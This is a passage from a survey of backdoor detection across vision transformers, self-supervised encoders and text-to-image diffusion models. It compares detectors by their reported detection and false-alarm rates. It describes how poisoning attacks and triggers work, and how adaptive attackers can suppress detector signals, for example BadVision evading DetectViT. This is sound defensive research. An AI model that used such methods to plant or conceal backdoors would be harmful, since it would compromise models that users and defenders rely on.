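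### Activation Clustering on a spiking transformer

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) applies both Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to SpikformerLite, a small transformer. The paper also attacks a convolutional network. Both are spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses instead of continuous values. The attack keeps the original labels and changes when events occur in a recording, so the trigger disappears if the events are added up over time. It works on all six combinations of the two networks and three datasets, each tested with three random seeds.

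This is close to the matched comparison needed to test transfer. The paper reports one positive detection result across all the defences it tests, and it checks whether a difference in data augmentation, rather than the trigger, produced that result.

The researchers kept every poisoned sample in the test pool but capped the clean ones at 3,000. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits recorded as events, the pool had 592 poisoned samples, and the cap raised their share from 10% to 16.5%. Activation Clustering improved sharply over this range in Guo and colleagues' experiment with convolutional networks on digits, so the cap probably made detection easier for this method.

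Spiking transformers differ from standard ViTs, and photographs cannot contain a trigger hidden in the timing of events. The closest evidence for ordinary vision transformers comes from Tajalli and colleagues, who report silhouette scores on ViT-Small, and Abad and colleagues, who test Spectral Signatures. The silhouette scores measure cluster separation but not detection, and the averages reported for Spectral Signatures combine a transformer with three convolutional networks.

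### Encoders trained without labels

Many vision transformers serve as encoders. An encoder turns an image into a vector, called an embedding, which other systems use for classification or captioning. It often learns from unlabelled images or image-caption pairs, so its training data has no target class in the usual sense. In that case, a detector that sorts samples by label needs another source of labels.

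*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) tests three detectors against an attack on self-supervised contrastive learning. SCAn identified the poisoned class on CIFAR-10 but failed completely on the larger ImageNet-100. With Activation Clustering, the attacked class had a lower silhouette score than the clean classes, although the method relies on poisoned classes scoring higher. PatchSearch, a detector designed for training without labels, found about half of the poisoned images. After this defence, the attack success rate was still 61.0% with the MoCo v2 training method and 77.1% with SimSiam.

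Beatrix's accuracy depends on the attack. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024), it separated 500 clean from 500 poisoned inputs with over 93% accuracy against BadEncoder, an attack that trains an encoder to place triggered images near a chosen target. Against INACTIVE, the paper's own attack, its accuracy was below 50%, no better than guessing.

MoCo v2 and SimSiam train an encoder without labels, and either could be used with a convolutional network or a transformer. These results are therefore evidence about the training method and the attack, but they don't show how much the architecture matters. If a clustering detector failed on a transformer encoder trained this way, the cause could be the lack of labels.

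### Dropping and shuffling patches

Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, proposed what they believed to be the first defence to use a property specific to vision transformers. It uses only the model's predicted labels. The defender cuts an image into patches and makes several altered copies, some with random patches removed and others with all the patches shuffled. The defender then counts how often each kind of alteration changes the predicted label.

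The two counts are meant to catch different triggers. Dropping patches often disables a backdoor triggered by a small sticker, so the label changes, whereas a transformer usually still recognises a clean image with some patches missing. Shuffling patches makes the object hard to recognise, but a trigger pattern that covers the whole image still works, so the label stays the same. The defender sets thresholds from fewer than 1,000 clean images. An image is suspicious if dropping patches changes its label more often than for 90% of clean images, or if shuffling changes it less often than for 90% of them.

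The researchers took networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a large photo dataset, and fine-tuned them on poisoned data. BadNets was about equally effective on both architectures. On CIFAR-10, for example, it succeeded on 98.5% of triggered images with the ViT and 97.2% with ResNet-18. The table gives detection results for BadNets and for ReFool, which blends a reflection into the image. The true negative rate is the share of clean images that the detector does not flag.

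| Trigger | Dataset | ViT, true positives | ViT, true negatives | ResNet-18, true positives | ResNet-18, true negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 99.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Patch | Traffic signs | 94.9% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Patch | Tiny-ImageNet | 95.8% | 64.8% | 99.0% | 56.5% |
| Reflection (ReFool) | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 83.2% | 48.9% | 89.3% |
| Reflection | Traffic signs | 84.1% | 95.6% | 80.2% | 96.6% |
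| Reflection | Tiny-ImageNet | 90.9% | 87.7% | 12.0% | 96.0% |

Here the defence works better on the transformer. With patch triggers, it finds similar shares of the poisoned images on both networks but raises fewer false alarms on the ViT. With reflection triggers on Tiny-ImageNet, it finds 90.9% of the poisoned images on the ViT and 12.0% on ResNet-18. Part of that gap comes from the operating point, since the method also flags 12.3% of clean images on the ViT, compared with 4.0% on ResNet-18.

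According to the paper's text, the method wrongly flags less than 3% of clean images on transformers, but the table lists a false positive rate of 35.2% for the ViT on Tiny-ImageNet with the patch trigger. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, many of them similar, so a clean image's label may change easily when patches are removed.

Doan and colleagues also used the method to clean a training set, the task for which researchers developed clustering detectors. They trained a network on the poisoned data for 50 epochs (passes through the dataset), removed the suspicious images and trained again. They had no clean images for setting thresholds, so they used the strictest ones, removing an image if its predicted label changed even once when patches were dropped or stayed the same after even one shuffle. Against patch triggers on CIFAR-10, this worked on a ViT without any clustering. The retrained model's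 attack success rate was 10.0%, about what guessing among ten classes would give, and its clean accuracy stayed at 98.9%. ResNet-18 lost about 4.5% of its accuracy because the filter removed more clean images.

### Clustering many versions of one image

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) screens inputs to an encoder of unknown origin. It clusters altered versions of a single image and needs no training data, labels or clean images.

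1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, or 256 in all, and mask them one at a time in random order. Keep the first three-quarters of the resulting sequence, because clean embeddings also change sharply once most of the image is gone.
2. Run every version through the encoder to obtain a sequence of embeddings.
3. Take the first five embeddings and compute the average cosine distance between them. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way.
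4. Multiply this average by a scaling factor s to get the radius for DBSCAN, and cluster the whole sequence.
5. Treat the image as clean if every embedding has the same cluster label, and as backdoored otherwise.

The method assumes that an active trigger dominates the image's embedding, so masking a few background patches barely moves the embedding. Once the mask covers enough of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps to a position determined by the rest of the image. A clean image has no trigger, so its embedding moves gradually.

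Some invented numbers illustrate how DBSCAN uses this difference. Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.002 apart on average. With s = 50, the radius is 0.1. If each later step moves the embedding by 0.01, DBSCAN can link each embedding to the next, and the whole path forms one cluster even if its two ends are far apart. For a triggered image, suppose the first five embeddings are only 0.0001 apart on average, which makes the radius 0.005. If the embedding later jumps by 0.3, DBSCAN cannot link the embeddings before the jump to those after it.

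Huang and colleagues set the scaling factor s to 5 for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 and to 50 for the large pre-trained encoders, although they found a wide range of values worked. The rule in step 5 may also contribute to false alarms. DBSCAN software commonly gives outliers their own label, and if this implementation keeps that label, a clean image with a single outlying embedding would count as backdoored.

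Poisoned samples made up 5% of each test set. BadCLIP uses an optimised patch as its trigger, while BadVision uses an optimised faint pattern over the whole image. BadVision targets the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images.

| Attack | Encoder | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
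| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | CLIP, ViT-L (in LLaVA-1.5) | 97.0% | 23.8% |

The two BadCLIP rows can be compared directly across architectures because they use the same attack, test images and scaling factor. The backdoor worked almost every time on both networks, and the detector did slightly better on the transformer. Patch processing, which the researchers ran for comparison, detected 83.0% of the triggered images on the transformer and 63.1% on ResNet-50, in line with the earlier results of Doan and colleagues.

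The weakness of BackdoorIDS is its high false positive rate. The ImageNet test with ViT-B/32 contained 2,500 triggered and 47,500 clean images. The detector caught about 2,400 of the triggered images but also flagged about 12,200 clean ones, so only one alarm in six was correct. The model's accuracy fell from 61.4% to 46.9% when rejected clean images were counted as errors. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 patches had a false positive rate of 6.7% and a true positive rate of 86.4%, so about two alarms in five would be correct.

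The order of masking hardly affected detection on ViT-B/32, with the true positive rate ranging from 95.0% to 96.5% over ten random orders. Strong JPEG compression mattered much more, and the detector stopped detecting BadCLIP triggers on this encoder at quality settings below 40.

### Disagreement between attention heads

The same team, Huang and colleagues, later developed DetectViT, which checks the [CLS] token's attention weights for the two signs of a trigger described earlier. It scores each image on the overlap between heads and the differences in their concentration, takes the highest value of each score across all layers, and flags the image if either exceeds a threshold.

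Each threshold is three standard deviations above the average score of 128 images presumed clean, which can come from an unrelated dataset. If the scores were normally distributed and these images were typical of those in use, each threshold would wrongly flag about 0.13% of clean inputs.

The DetectViT paper also tests patch processing and BackdoorIDS, and covers nine attacks on transformers. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, as percentages.

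| Attack | Model | Patch processing | BackdoorIDS | DetectViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT (patch) | DeiT-T | 90.6 / 18.4 | 80.8 / 9.7 | 100 / 1.6 |
| TrojViT (several patches) | DeiT-S | 87.6 / 21.4 | 5.0 / 10.8 | 90.8 / 5.9 |
| BadCLIP (patch) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 87.0 / 26.8 | 93.2 / 16.9 | 100 / 0.2 |
| BadVision (whole image) | LLaVA-1.5 | not applicable | 96.0 / 16.0 | 96.0 / 3.0 |
| BadEncoder (patch) | ViT-T | 85.4 / 21.6 | 96.0 / 17.1 | 99.4 / 5.3 |
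| Drupe (patch) | ViT-T | 76.0 / 23.7 | 95.1 / 22.1 | 95.6 / 4.4 |
| Low-Frequency (whole image) | ViT-S | 100 / 17.1 | 0 / 26.0 | 93.4 / 7.1 |
| Label-Consistent (clean label) | ViT-S | 0 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 25.5 | 94.0 / 6.5 |
| Blended-Optimized (whole image) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 88.2 / 20.9 | 45.0 / 12.8 | 99.1 / 0.6 |

DetectViT has the lowest false positive rate in every row and a true positive rate of at least 90%. The difference is large in practice. On the BadCLIP test set, DetectViT would catch all 2,500 triggered images and raise about 80 false alarms. The same researchers built two of the three detectors and ran all the comparisons, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

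The low false positive rate also depends on the calibration images. On BadCLIP, it was 0.17% with 128 photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but 8.5% with 128 photographs from Food101, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms instead of 80. A defender who has no clean images like those the model receives in use cannot tell in advance which source will work well.

The form of a trigger does not always predict which score will detect it. Drupe uses a patch, which normally makes all the attention heads focus on the same place. But Drupe is also trained to make triggered embeddings resemble clean ones, which apparently keeps the heads from converging. DetectViT detects Drupe almost entirely through differences in concentration.

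The researchers also tested attackers who know about the detector and train the model to keep its scores low. When BadCLIP suppressed only the agreement between heads, the other score still caught every triggered image. Suppressing both scores reduced detection to 0.3%, but the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 14.9%. When BadVision suppressed the differences in concentration, DetectViT found none of the triggered images, and the attack still succeeded on 35% of them with almost no loss of caption quality. The paper describes DetectViT's signals as unavoidable in ViT backdoors, but an undetected success rate of 35% could be enough for an attacker who can try several images.

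DetectViT needs a [CLS] token, so it cannot run unchanged on a model such as Swin. It is also a test-time detector. A defender could use the same calculation to score training images, but the experiments do not include that task.

### Clusters without latent separability

BackdoorIDS clusters embeddings successfully on several transformers, but Activation Clustering and CCA-UD may not work on them. Those methods depend on poisoned samples lying apart from clean samples of the target class, whereas BackdoorIDS depends on a triggered image lying apart from the same image with its trigger disabled.

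BackdoorIDS can detect triggered images even when they are not separable from clean images in latent space. BadEncoder trains an encoder to place triggered images near the target. If it succeeds fully, a cat with the trigger lies among images of the target class, and clustering that class would not find it. When the mask disables the trigger, the embedding moves back towards the other cats. BackdoorIDS detects this jump, which is no smaller when the triggered cat blends in perfectly with the target class. Its true positive rate of 96.0% on BadEncoder therefore does not show that the triggered images were separable in latent space.

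BackdoorIDS's failures also do not disprove latent separability. It detected none of the images with the Low-Frequency trigger, although it flagged 26% of clean images. Huang and colleagues suggest that such triggers leave embeddings largely indistinguishable from clean ones, but then the detector should have flagged triggered and clean images at about the same rate. More likely, the trigger covers the whole image and weakens gradually as patches are removed, so the embedding never changes abruptly.

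DeDe, another detector in the comparison, also suggests that the embeddings of clean and triggered images may not be the same. DeDe trains a second network to reconstruct images from their embeddings and flags those it reconstructs badly. Its AUC on the Low-Frequency attack was 0.00, whereas indistinguishable scores would give about 0.5. DeDe therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, but it scored clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. This does not prove that the embeddings form two clusters, because the reconstruction error also depends on the image itself.

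The Low-Frequency trigger must have affected the predictions of the model trained for the DetectViT experiments, because patch processing flagged all of the triggered images but only 17% of the clean ones. But Karayalçin and colleagues excluded the attack after finding success rates below 5% in the ViTs available from BackdoorBench.

The detection rates on ordinary vision transformers thus support masking and attention as signals, but clustering training samples by their features remains largely untested. A method called BYE combines attention with clustering. According to the BackdoorIDS paper by Huang and colleagues, BYE computes attention maps for a whole training set and divides the samples into two clusters to find the poisoned ones, as Activation Clustering does with feature vectors. BYE relies on patch triggers concentrating attention in a small region, and the paper reports that this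 cue does not work for triggers blended across the whole image.

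## Image generators: clustering without class labels

A vision transformer trained as a classifier gives every image a label, so a defender can inspect one class at a time. A diffusion model outputs images instead of labels. Its training images may have free-form captions or no text at all, and the defender may never see the training data. Whether clustering still works depends on how the model turns noise into an image and how the attacker interferes with that process.

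### Training and sampling

Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε in proportions that depend on the timestep t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The factor ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last. When it is 0.25, the noisy image is 0.5x₀ + 0.87ε. The network learns to predict the noise ε. In a text-to-image model, it also receives a prompt c, and the loss is the squared error ‖ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − ε‖², averaged over images, noise and timesteps.

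The text-to-image experiments below mostly use Stable Diffusion, an openly available family of models, with 50 denoising steps. Its text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector. The denoiser, the network that predicts the noise, receives these vectors through cross-attention, in which every position in the image assigns a weight to every token.

### How a backdoor changes the output

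In 2023, Chou, Chen and Ho published BadDiffusion, one of the first backdoor attacks on diffusion models, which puts the trigger in the starting noise. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, tested BadDiffusion with a grey box as the trigger and a picture of a cat as the target. The backdoored model generates ordinary images from ordinary noise, but produces the cat when the noise contains the grey box.

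A simplified calculation shows what the attacker has to change. Let y be the target image and k the trigger. During training, the noisy versions of y must end in noise plus k, for example

x_t = √ᾱ_t y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) k + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The usual sampling formula estimates the finished image as (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t, where ε̂ is the predicted noise. This equals y only if the network outputs

ε̂ = ε + [(1 − √ᾱ_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)] k.

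The network has to predict the trigger along with the noise, so the attacker must alter the loss as well as the data. *GoodDiffusion* (2026), a paper on image-to-image diffusion models, gives the combined loss as (1 − π)L_clean + πL_poisoned, where π is the poisoning rate.

In a text-to-image model, the attacker can put the trigger in the prompt instead of the noise. Rickrolling retrains only the text encoder, so that a single unusual character makes it treat the prompt as the attacker's text. VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights for the denoiser. EvilEdit directly edits the denoiser's cross-attention weights. The trigger may produce a fixed image, add a patch to an otherwise normal picture, change the style, or replace one object with another.

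The trigger's location determines which defences can work. A trigger in the noise changes the noise distribution. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a detector called DisDet uses this change to catch nearly all inputs with such triggers. DisDet fails on prompt triggers, which leave the noise unchanged.

### Attacks that leave poisoned data behind

Clustering requires a training set that contains the poisoned samples. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares what earlier attacks need to modify. BadDiffusion and two related attacks change the training data, the loss and the sampling procedure. Rickrolling and BadT2I, which teaches the denoiser to respond to text triggers, change the data and the loss. An attacker who changes the loss controls the training and can withhold the poisoned data from the defender.

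The table shows how much poisoned data was used for several attacks that Lin and colleagues tested, along with the results. For attacks with fixed target images, the result is the mean squared error between the generated image and the target. For the other attacks, it is the success rate as judged by GPT-4o.

| Attack | Trigger | Effect | Poisoned data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Grey box in the noise | Fixed image | 10% of the data | Error 0.020 |
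| VillanDiffusion (text version) | "latte coffee" in the prompt | Fixed image | 100% of the data | Error 0.001 |
| BadT2I (patch) | Text in the prompt | Patch in a corner | 500 samples | 99.6% |
| BadT2I (object) | Text in the prompt | Cat instead of dog | 500 samples | 40.3% |
| PaaS (textual inversion) | Text in the prompt | Cat instead of dog | 6 samples | 88.7% |
| EvilEdit | Text in the prompt | Cat instead of dog | None | 61.1% |
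| BiBadDiff | No secret trigger in the prompt | Patch in a corner | 850 samples | 34.1% |

EvilEdit leaves no training samples to cluster. PaaS needs only six samples, so few that CCA-UD could flag them only as outliers. The text version of VillanDiffusion poisons all the training data, so there is no clean group for comparison.

BiBadDiff, by Pan and colleagues, is the only attack in the table that changes just the dataset. They added a trigger to images from other classes and gave these images the target class's caption, such as "A photo of a garbage truck". In one experiment with 10% of the data poisoned, 54% of the images generated from this caption showed the wrong object with the trigger, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the trigger, and 26.1% were normal. The training data resembles that of BadNets, but an ordinary caption activates the attack, and the model behaves normally only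 for other captions.

Lin and colleagues found BiBadDiff much less effective with detailed captions. Its success rate was 34.1%, and the model met 19.5% of the requirements in clean prompts, compared with 84.5% under the BadT2I patch attack. They suggest the attack works better with short captions that name a class. The evidence for an attack that a defender could find by clustering the training data therefore comes mainly from datasets that still have classes.

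### Replacing the labels

When every caption follows the pattern "A photo of a [class name]", the defender can use the caption as a label. ImageNette, one of the datasets that Pan and colleagues used, has ten classes. If the classes are equal in size, poisoning 1% to 10% of the dataset gives a class poisoning ratio of about 9% to 50%, a range in which CCA-UD worked on convolutional networks.

A defender could also train an ordinary classifier on the same images and captions, then apply CCA-UD or Activation Clustering to it instead of using the diffusion model's features. This would avoid most of the difficulties specific to diffusion models. Pan and colleagues did not test either method, but when they trained ResNet-50 on the poisoned ImageNette data, it learned the backdoor. With one patch trigger, the attack success rate was 87.1% at 1% poisoning and 99.4% at 5%.

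Class labels are harder to replace when captions are free-form. A defender could group the captions by topic, but a trigger phrase can appear in captions on any topic. Suppose a set of 40,000 image–caption pairs contains 500 poisoned pairs spread evenly across the topics. A group of 1,000 pairs would then contain about 12 poisoned ones, or 1.25%. Activation Clustering already failed at the lowest ratio in the digit experiment, which was twice as high.

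Grouping by the training image works better if the attacker uses one target image for all poisoned pairs. At a 10% poisoning rate, a training set the size of CIFAR-10 would contain about 5,000 copies of that image. A search for identical files would find them without a trained model or clustering. If the copies differ slightly, the defender can use a network trained to recognise copied images. Pan and colleagues used one such network, SSCD, to measure how closely generated images resemble training images. They found that even pairs with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 looked strikingly similar.

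Duplicates alone do not prove an attack, because ordinary datasets also contain them, but their captions provide further evidence. Copies of a product photo probably have similar captions, whereas a target image for a prompt trigger may appear with captions about unrelated subjects that share one word or character. A search for duplicates fails if the attacker uses many different images of cats or adds a patch to 500 different pictures. To find a patch, the defender would have to compare parts of images instead of whole ones.

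Replacing an object creates a mismatch between image and caption, much like a dirty label. If the training set pairs "beautiful dog" with pictures of zebras, an independent model that compares images with text might flag the pairs. When the attacker only adds a patch, the rest of the picture still fits the caption, so this check is less likely to work.

### Replacing the feature vector

A diffusion model's activations change with the timestep and the noise, so the defender could make training samples comparable by adding the same noise to each at the same timestep. The best timestep could depend on whether the trigger is in the caption or is a patch in the image. Little of the image remains at a late timestep, so the activations depend mainly on the caption, whereas most of the image is visible at an early one.

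Averaging over all timesteps avoids this choice but can hide a brief change. If the trigger shifts a feature by the same amount at five of 50 timesteps and has no effect at the others, the average shifts by a tenth of that amount. If the feature's ordinary variation is independent between timesteps, averaging also reduces that variation by a factor of seven, so the shift becomes only 1.4 times smaller relative to it. If the variation is the same at every timestep, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the relative shift becomes ten times smaller. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) instead follows attention features from one timestep to the next.

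The defender also has to choose a part of the model. Each option suits different attacks.

| Features | Possible advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Rickrolling changes these vectors directly | VillanDiffusion and EvilEdit leave the encoder unchanged |
| Cross-attention maps | Show how each token affects the image | Object replacements may leave them looking normal |
| Middle layers of the denoiser | Contain information about both image and prompt | Long vectors that change with the timestep |
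| Noise predictions | Available without access to the weights | A full prediction is long and depends on the noise |

The length of the noise predictions is a practical problem. Stable Diffusion v1 represents a 512 by 512 image as a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, so one noise prediction has 16,384 entries. That is nearly twice the length at which SCAn and Beatrix failed on the clothes task. Joining the predictions from 50 timesteps would give 819,200 entries. Other generators may be easier. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each image into a single vector and then reconstructs the image from it.

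Lin and colleagues looked for neurons in the denoiser that react to a trigger. In a model attacked with BadDiffusion, some neurons activated much more strongly on triggered noise at the start of generation, and the difference gradually shrank. In a text-to-image model attacked by personalisation (fine-tuning on a handful of pictures of one object), the activations of different neurons were more alike, and larger differences appeared later. A defender who recorded only the first steps might miss the second backdoor.

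These measurements do not establish latent separability, because the researchers knew which inputs had the trigger, as Karayalçin and colleagues did in their study of vision transformers, and did not cluster the activations. None of the benchmark's four defences clusters training samples either. They inspect prompts or noise, or look for a backdoor in the finished model and remove it.

### Replacing the classifier head

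The poisoned-cluster test by Guo and colleagues counts changed labels, but a diffusion model turns altered features into a picture, not a class.

One substitute is to add the suspect cluster's deviation to the denoiser's activations while it generates images from unrelated prompts. A separate image classifier could then check whether the suspicious object or patch appears. The defender would have to choose a layer and a range of timesteps. The test would also be slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per image on one graphics card, so testing 20 clusters with 100 prompts each would take almost eight hours.

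The defender could also use the diffusion model as a classifier by adding noise to an image, predicting that noise under each candidate caption, and choosing the caption with the smallest error. Pan and colleagues found that such diffusion classifiers had lower attack success rates than ordinary classifiers trained on poisoned data. This robustness may make them less useful for CCA-UD, which needs the trigger's features to change the label.

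### When attention maps become alike

Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed T2IShield for defenders who have a downloaded text-to-image model and can read its activations. It checks prompts at inference time rather than training samples. For each token, the method averages the cross-attention maps over 50 timesteps. On a clean prompt, the map for "dog" differs from the map for "beach" because the two words affect different parts of the image. A trigger can force the whole image towards the target, making the maps for all tokens similar, which the researchers call the assimilation phenomenon.

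The simpler of their two tests measures how far the maps lie from their mean:

F = (1/L) Σ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖,

where L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ the average map of token i, and M̄ the mean over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens and an image has two positions. With the maps (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), F is 0.42. If a trigger changes them to (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), F falls to 0.07. T2IShield flags a prompt if F is below 2.5, a threshold that suits the larger maps of the real model.

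The other test uses the covariance of the maps:

1. Flatten each token's map into a vector and reduce it to 20 numbers with PCA.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these vectors across the tokens. It has the same size for every prompt, regardless of length.
3. Take the matrix logarithm, which makes ordinary straight-line distances between such matrices meaningful.
4. Use linear discriminant analysis to find the line that best separates triggered prompts from clean ones.

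The last step is supervised, and the researchers trained it on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. The test set was the same size but had different triggers and target images. The table gives averages over four triggers for each attack. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that have a trigger.

| Attack | Test | Precision | True positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Distance from mean | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
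| Rickrolling | Covariance | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | Distance from mean | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Covariance | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

The average F1 score is 86.5% for the distance test and 88.9% for the covariance test, and the tests take about 10 milliseconds per prompt. Both raise many false alarms. If half the prompts in each row had a trigger, as in the full test set, the distance test would have flagged about 49% of the clean prompts for VillanDiffusion, and the covariance test about 23%. The covariance test's performance also depends on which attacks are in its training data. When it was trained only on Rickrolling, its F1 score on VillanDiffusion was 79.0%.

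T2IShield then searches each flagged prompt for the trigger. It splits the prompt in half, generates an image from each half, keeps the half that still produces a similar picture, and repeats this until one token remains. The best version found triggers with an F1 score of 86.4%. Editing the text encoder to neutralise the triggers reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

Rickrolling and this version of VillanDiffusion replace the whole image, which probably makes them easier to detect with a test for assimilation. Lin and colleagues saw assimilation clearly with VillanDiffusion but not with EvilEdit. EvilEdit replaced a dog with a cat, which left most of the picture unchanged, and each token kept a distinct attention map.

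A clustering detector could borrow T2IShield's covariance features. A 20 by 20 covariance matrix has only 210 distinct entries, far fewer than a full noise prediction. The defender could compute one for every training caption and cluster the matrices without labelled attacks. But the linear discriminant was fitted using labels, so its success does not show that DBSCAN or k-means would find the same division. Clean captions might also form groups by length or subject.

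### Changes between noise predictions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, developed TNC-Defense for an auditor who cannot see a model's weights but receives its noise predictions. TNC stands for temporal noise consistency. At every step, the detector computes the mean squared difference between two successive predictions:

TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε̂_t(c), ε̂_{t−1}(c)).

On clean prompts, the difference between predictions at consecutive timesteps stays within a stable range. When a trigger redirects the image, the difference rises sharply at some timesteps. Each pair of predictions yields one number, so a run of 50 steps gives a curve of 49 numbers instead of hundreds of thousands of entries.

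The auditor needs 500 clean prompts to compute the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t at every timestep. A prompt is suspicious if its value exceeds μ_t + k_t σ_t at any checked timestep. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5, where clean predictions vary most, to 6, where they vary least. With a fixed threshold, checking more timesteps would cause more false alarms. If the values were independent and normally distributed and the threshold were three standard deviations above the mean, about 4% of clean prompts would fail at least one of 30 checks, and about 33% would fail at least one of 300.

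The main experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts per attack, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing. UFID compares several images generated from slightly altered versions of a prompt, and NaviT2I measures changes in neuron activations at the first step.

| Attack | T2IShield, distance | T2IShield, covariance | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
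| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.914 | 0.938 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 0.496 | 0.511 | 0.589 | 0.745 | 0.912 |
| EvilEdit | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.744 |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.637 | 0.724 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.962 |
| Personalisation | 0.531 | 0.591 | 0.667 | 0.527 | 0.749 |
| Average | 0.538 | 0.565 | 0.645 | 0.751 | 0.861 |

TNC-Defense has the best result in every row. It outperforms NaviT2I by an average of 11 percentage points, which the paper reports as an 11% improvement. T2IShield performs at chance level on EvilEdit and on BadT2I, which adds a patch to the picture. This supports the observation that attention maps become similar mainly when the backdoor controls the whole image.

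The EvilEdit result is hard to interpret. The triggered prompts all contained "beautiful dog" or "beautiful dogs", while the clean ones did not mention dogs, so the detector may have reacted partly to the subject. The backdoor also worked on only 46.8% of the triggered prompts. A detector that flagged exactly those prompts and no clean ones would have an accuracy of 0.734, close to the measured 0.744. A low success rate does not explain the result for the personalisation attack, which succeeded on 92.9% of its prompts.

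The anomalies appear in roughly the first 20% of generation for BadT2I, but can appear anywhere in the first 60% for EvilEdit and personalisation. NaviT2I examines only the first step, and Wang, Gu and colleagues say this is why it fails on personalisation. A clustering detector that used activations from one early timestep could have the same problem.

An attempt to evade the detector by training BadT2I only on timesteps outside the checked range did not produce a working backdoor. Penalising large changes between noise predictions made detection harder but visibly damaged the generated images. The detector is also sensitive to the guidance setting, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. Accuracy fell considerably when the clean baseline used a different value from the inspected run, so the auditor needs a separate baseline for each setting.

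The method also works on larger models, but less accurately. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, average accuracy over four attacks fell to 0.785. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer as its denoiser and predicts a direction of change instead of the noise. After the researchers adapted the measure to compare successive intermediate images, accuracy was 0.767 and 0.854 on the two BadT2I attacks. NaviT2I performed at chance on both.

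TNC-Defense repairs the model by fine-tuning it only at the suspicious timesteps, using images from a separate reference model. Across four attacks, this repair reduced the average attack success rate from 84.9% to 1.5%.

Like T2IShield, TNC-Defense checks prompts while the model is in use. A defender who has the training captions could compute a curve for each one and cluster the curves. All the curves have the same length, and each entry has the same role in every curve. They come from the finished model, unlike training-loss curves. Wang, Gu and colleagues compare each curve with a clean baseline but do not cluster them, so it is unknown whether the curves of triggered captions would form a group.

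### When the defender has only the model

A defender who downloads a model without its training data can inspect images generated by the model instead. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) searches for a possible noise trigger, then generates several images with it. If the trigger is real, all of them should show the target. The method flags the model if images from ordinary noise are at least five times as diverse as those from noise with the recovered trigger. This test looks for a tight group, but it compares images instead of internal features. It may miss a backdoor that adds only a small patch, because the patch leaves most of the diversity intact.

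Generated images can also reveal poisoning that an ordinary caption activates. In the garbage-truck experiment, 73.4% of the images generated from the target caption contained the trigger, compared with about half of the training images with that caption. Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. They ran three existing detectors on the training images and on an equal number of generated images. The AUC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, by 0.001 to 0.252.

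None of the three detectors clusters features, but a clustering detector could use the same images, with each image's prompt as its label. Activation Clustering treats the smaller group as poisoned, so the higher share of images containing the trigger would mislead it, though not necessarily CCA-UD.

The mix of generated images also changes with the poisoning rate. At 1%, most images with the trigger still show the object in the caption, so they resemble clean-label poison. At 10%, most show the wrong object and resemble dirty-label poison. If a secret word in the prompt activates the backdoor, images generated from ordinary captions include neither kind, so the defender has to find the word first.

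## Transformer models of text and code

Text-to-image models use a transformer to encode the prompt. In a language model, the transformer also generates the output, and its tokens are words or pieces of words instead of image patches. An image has a fixed number of patches, but a comment may have ten tokens and a source file several thousand. Clustering needs vectors of equal length, so the defender has to reduce each text to one vector.

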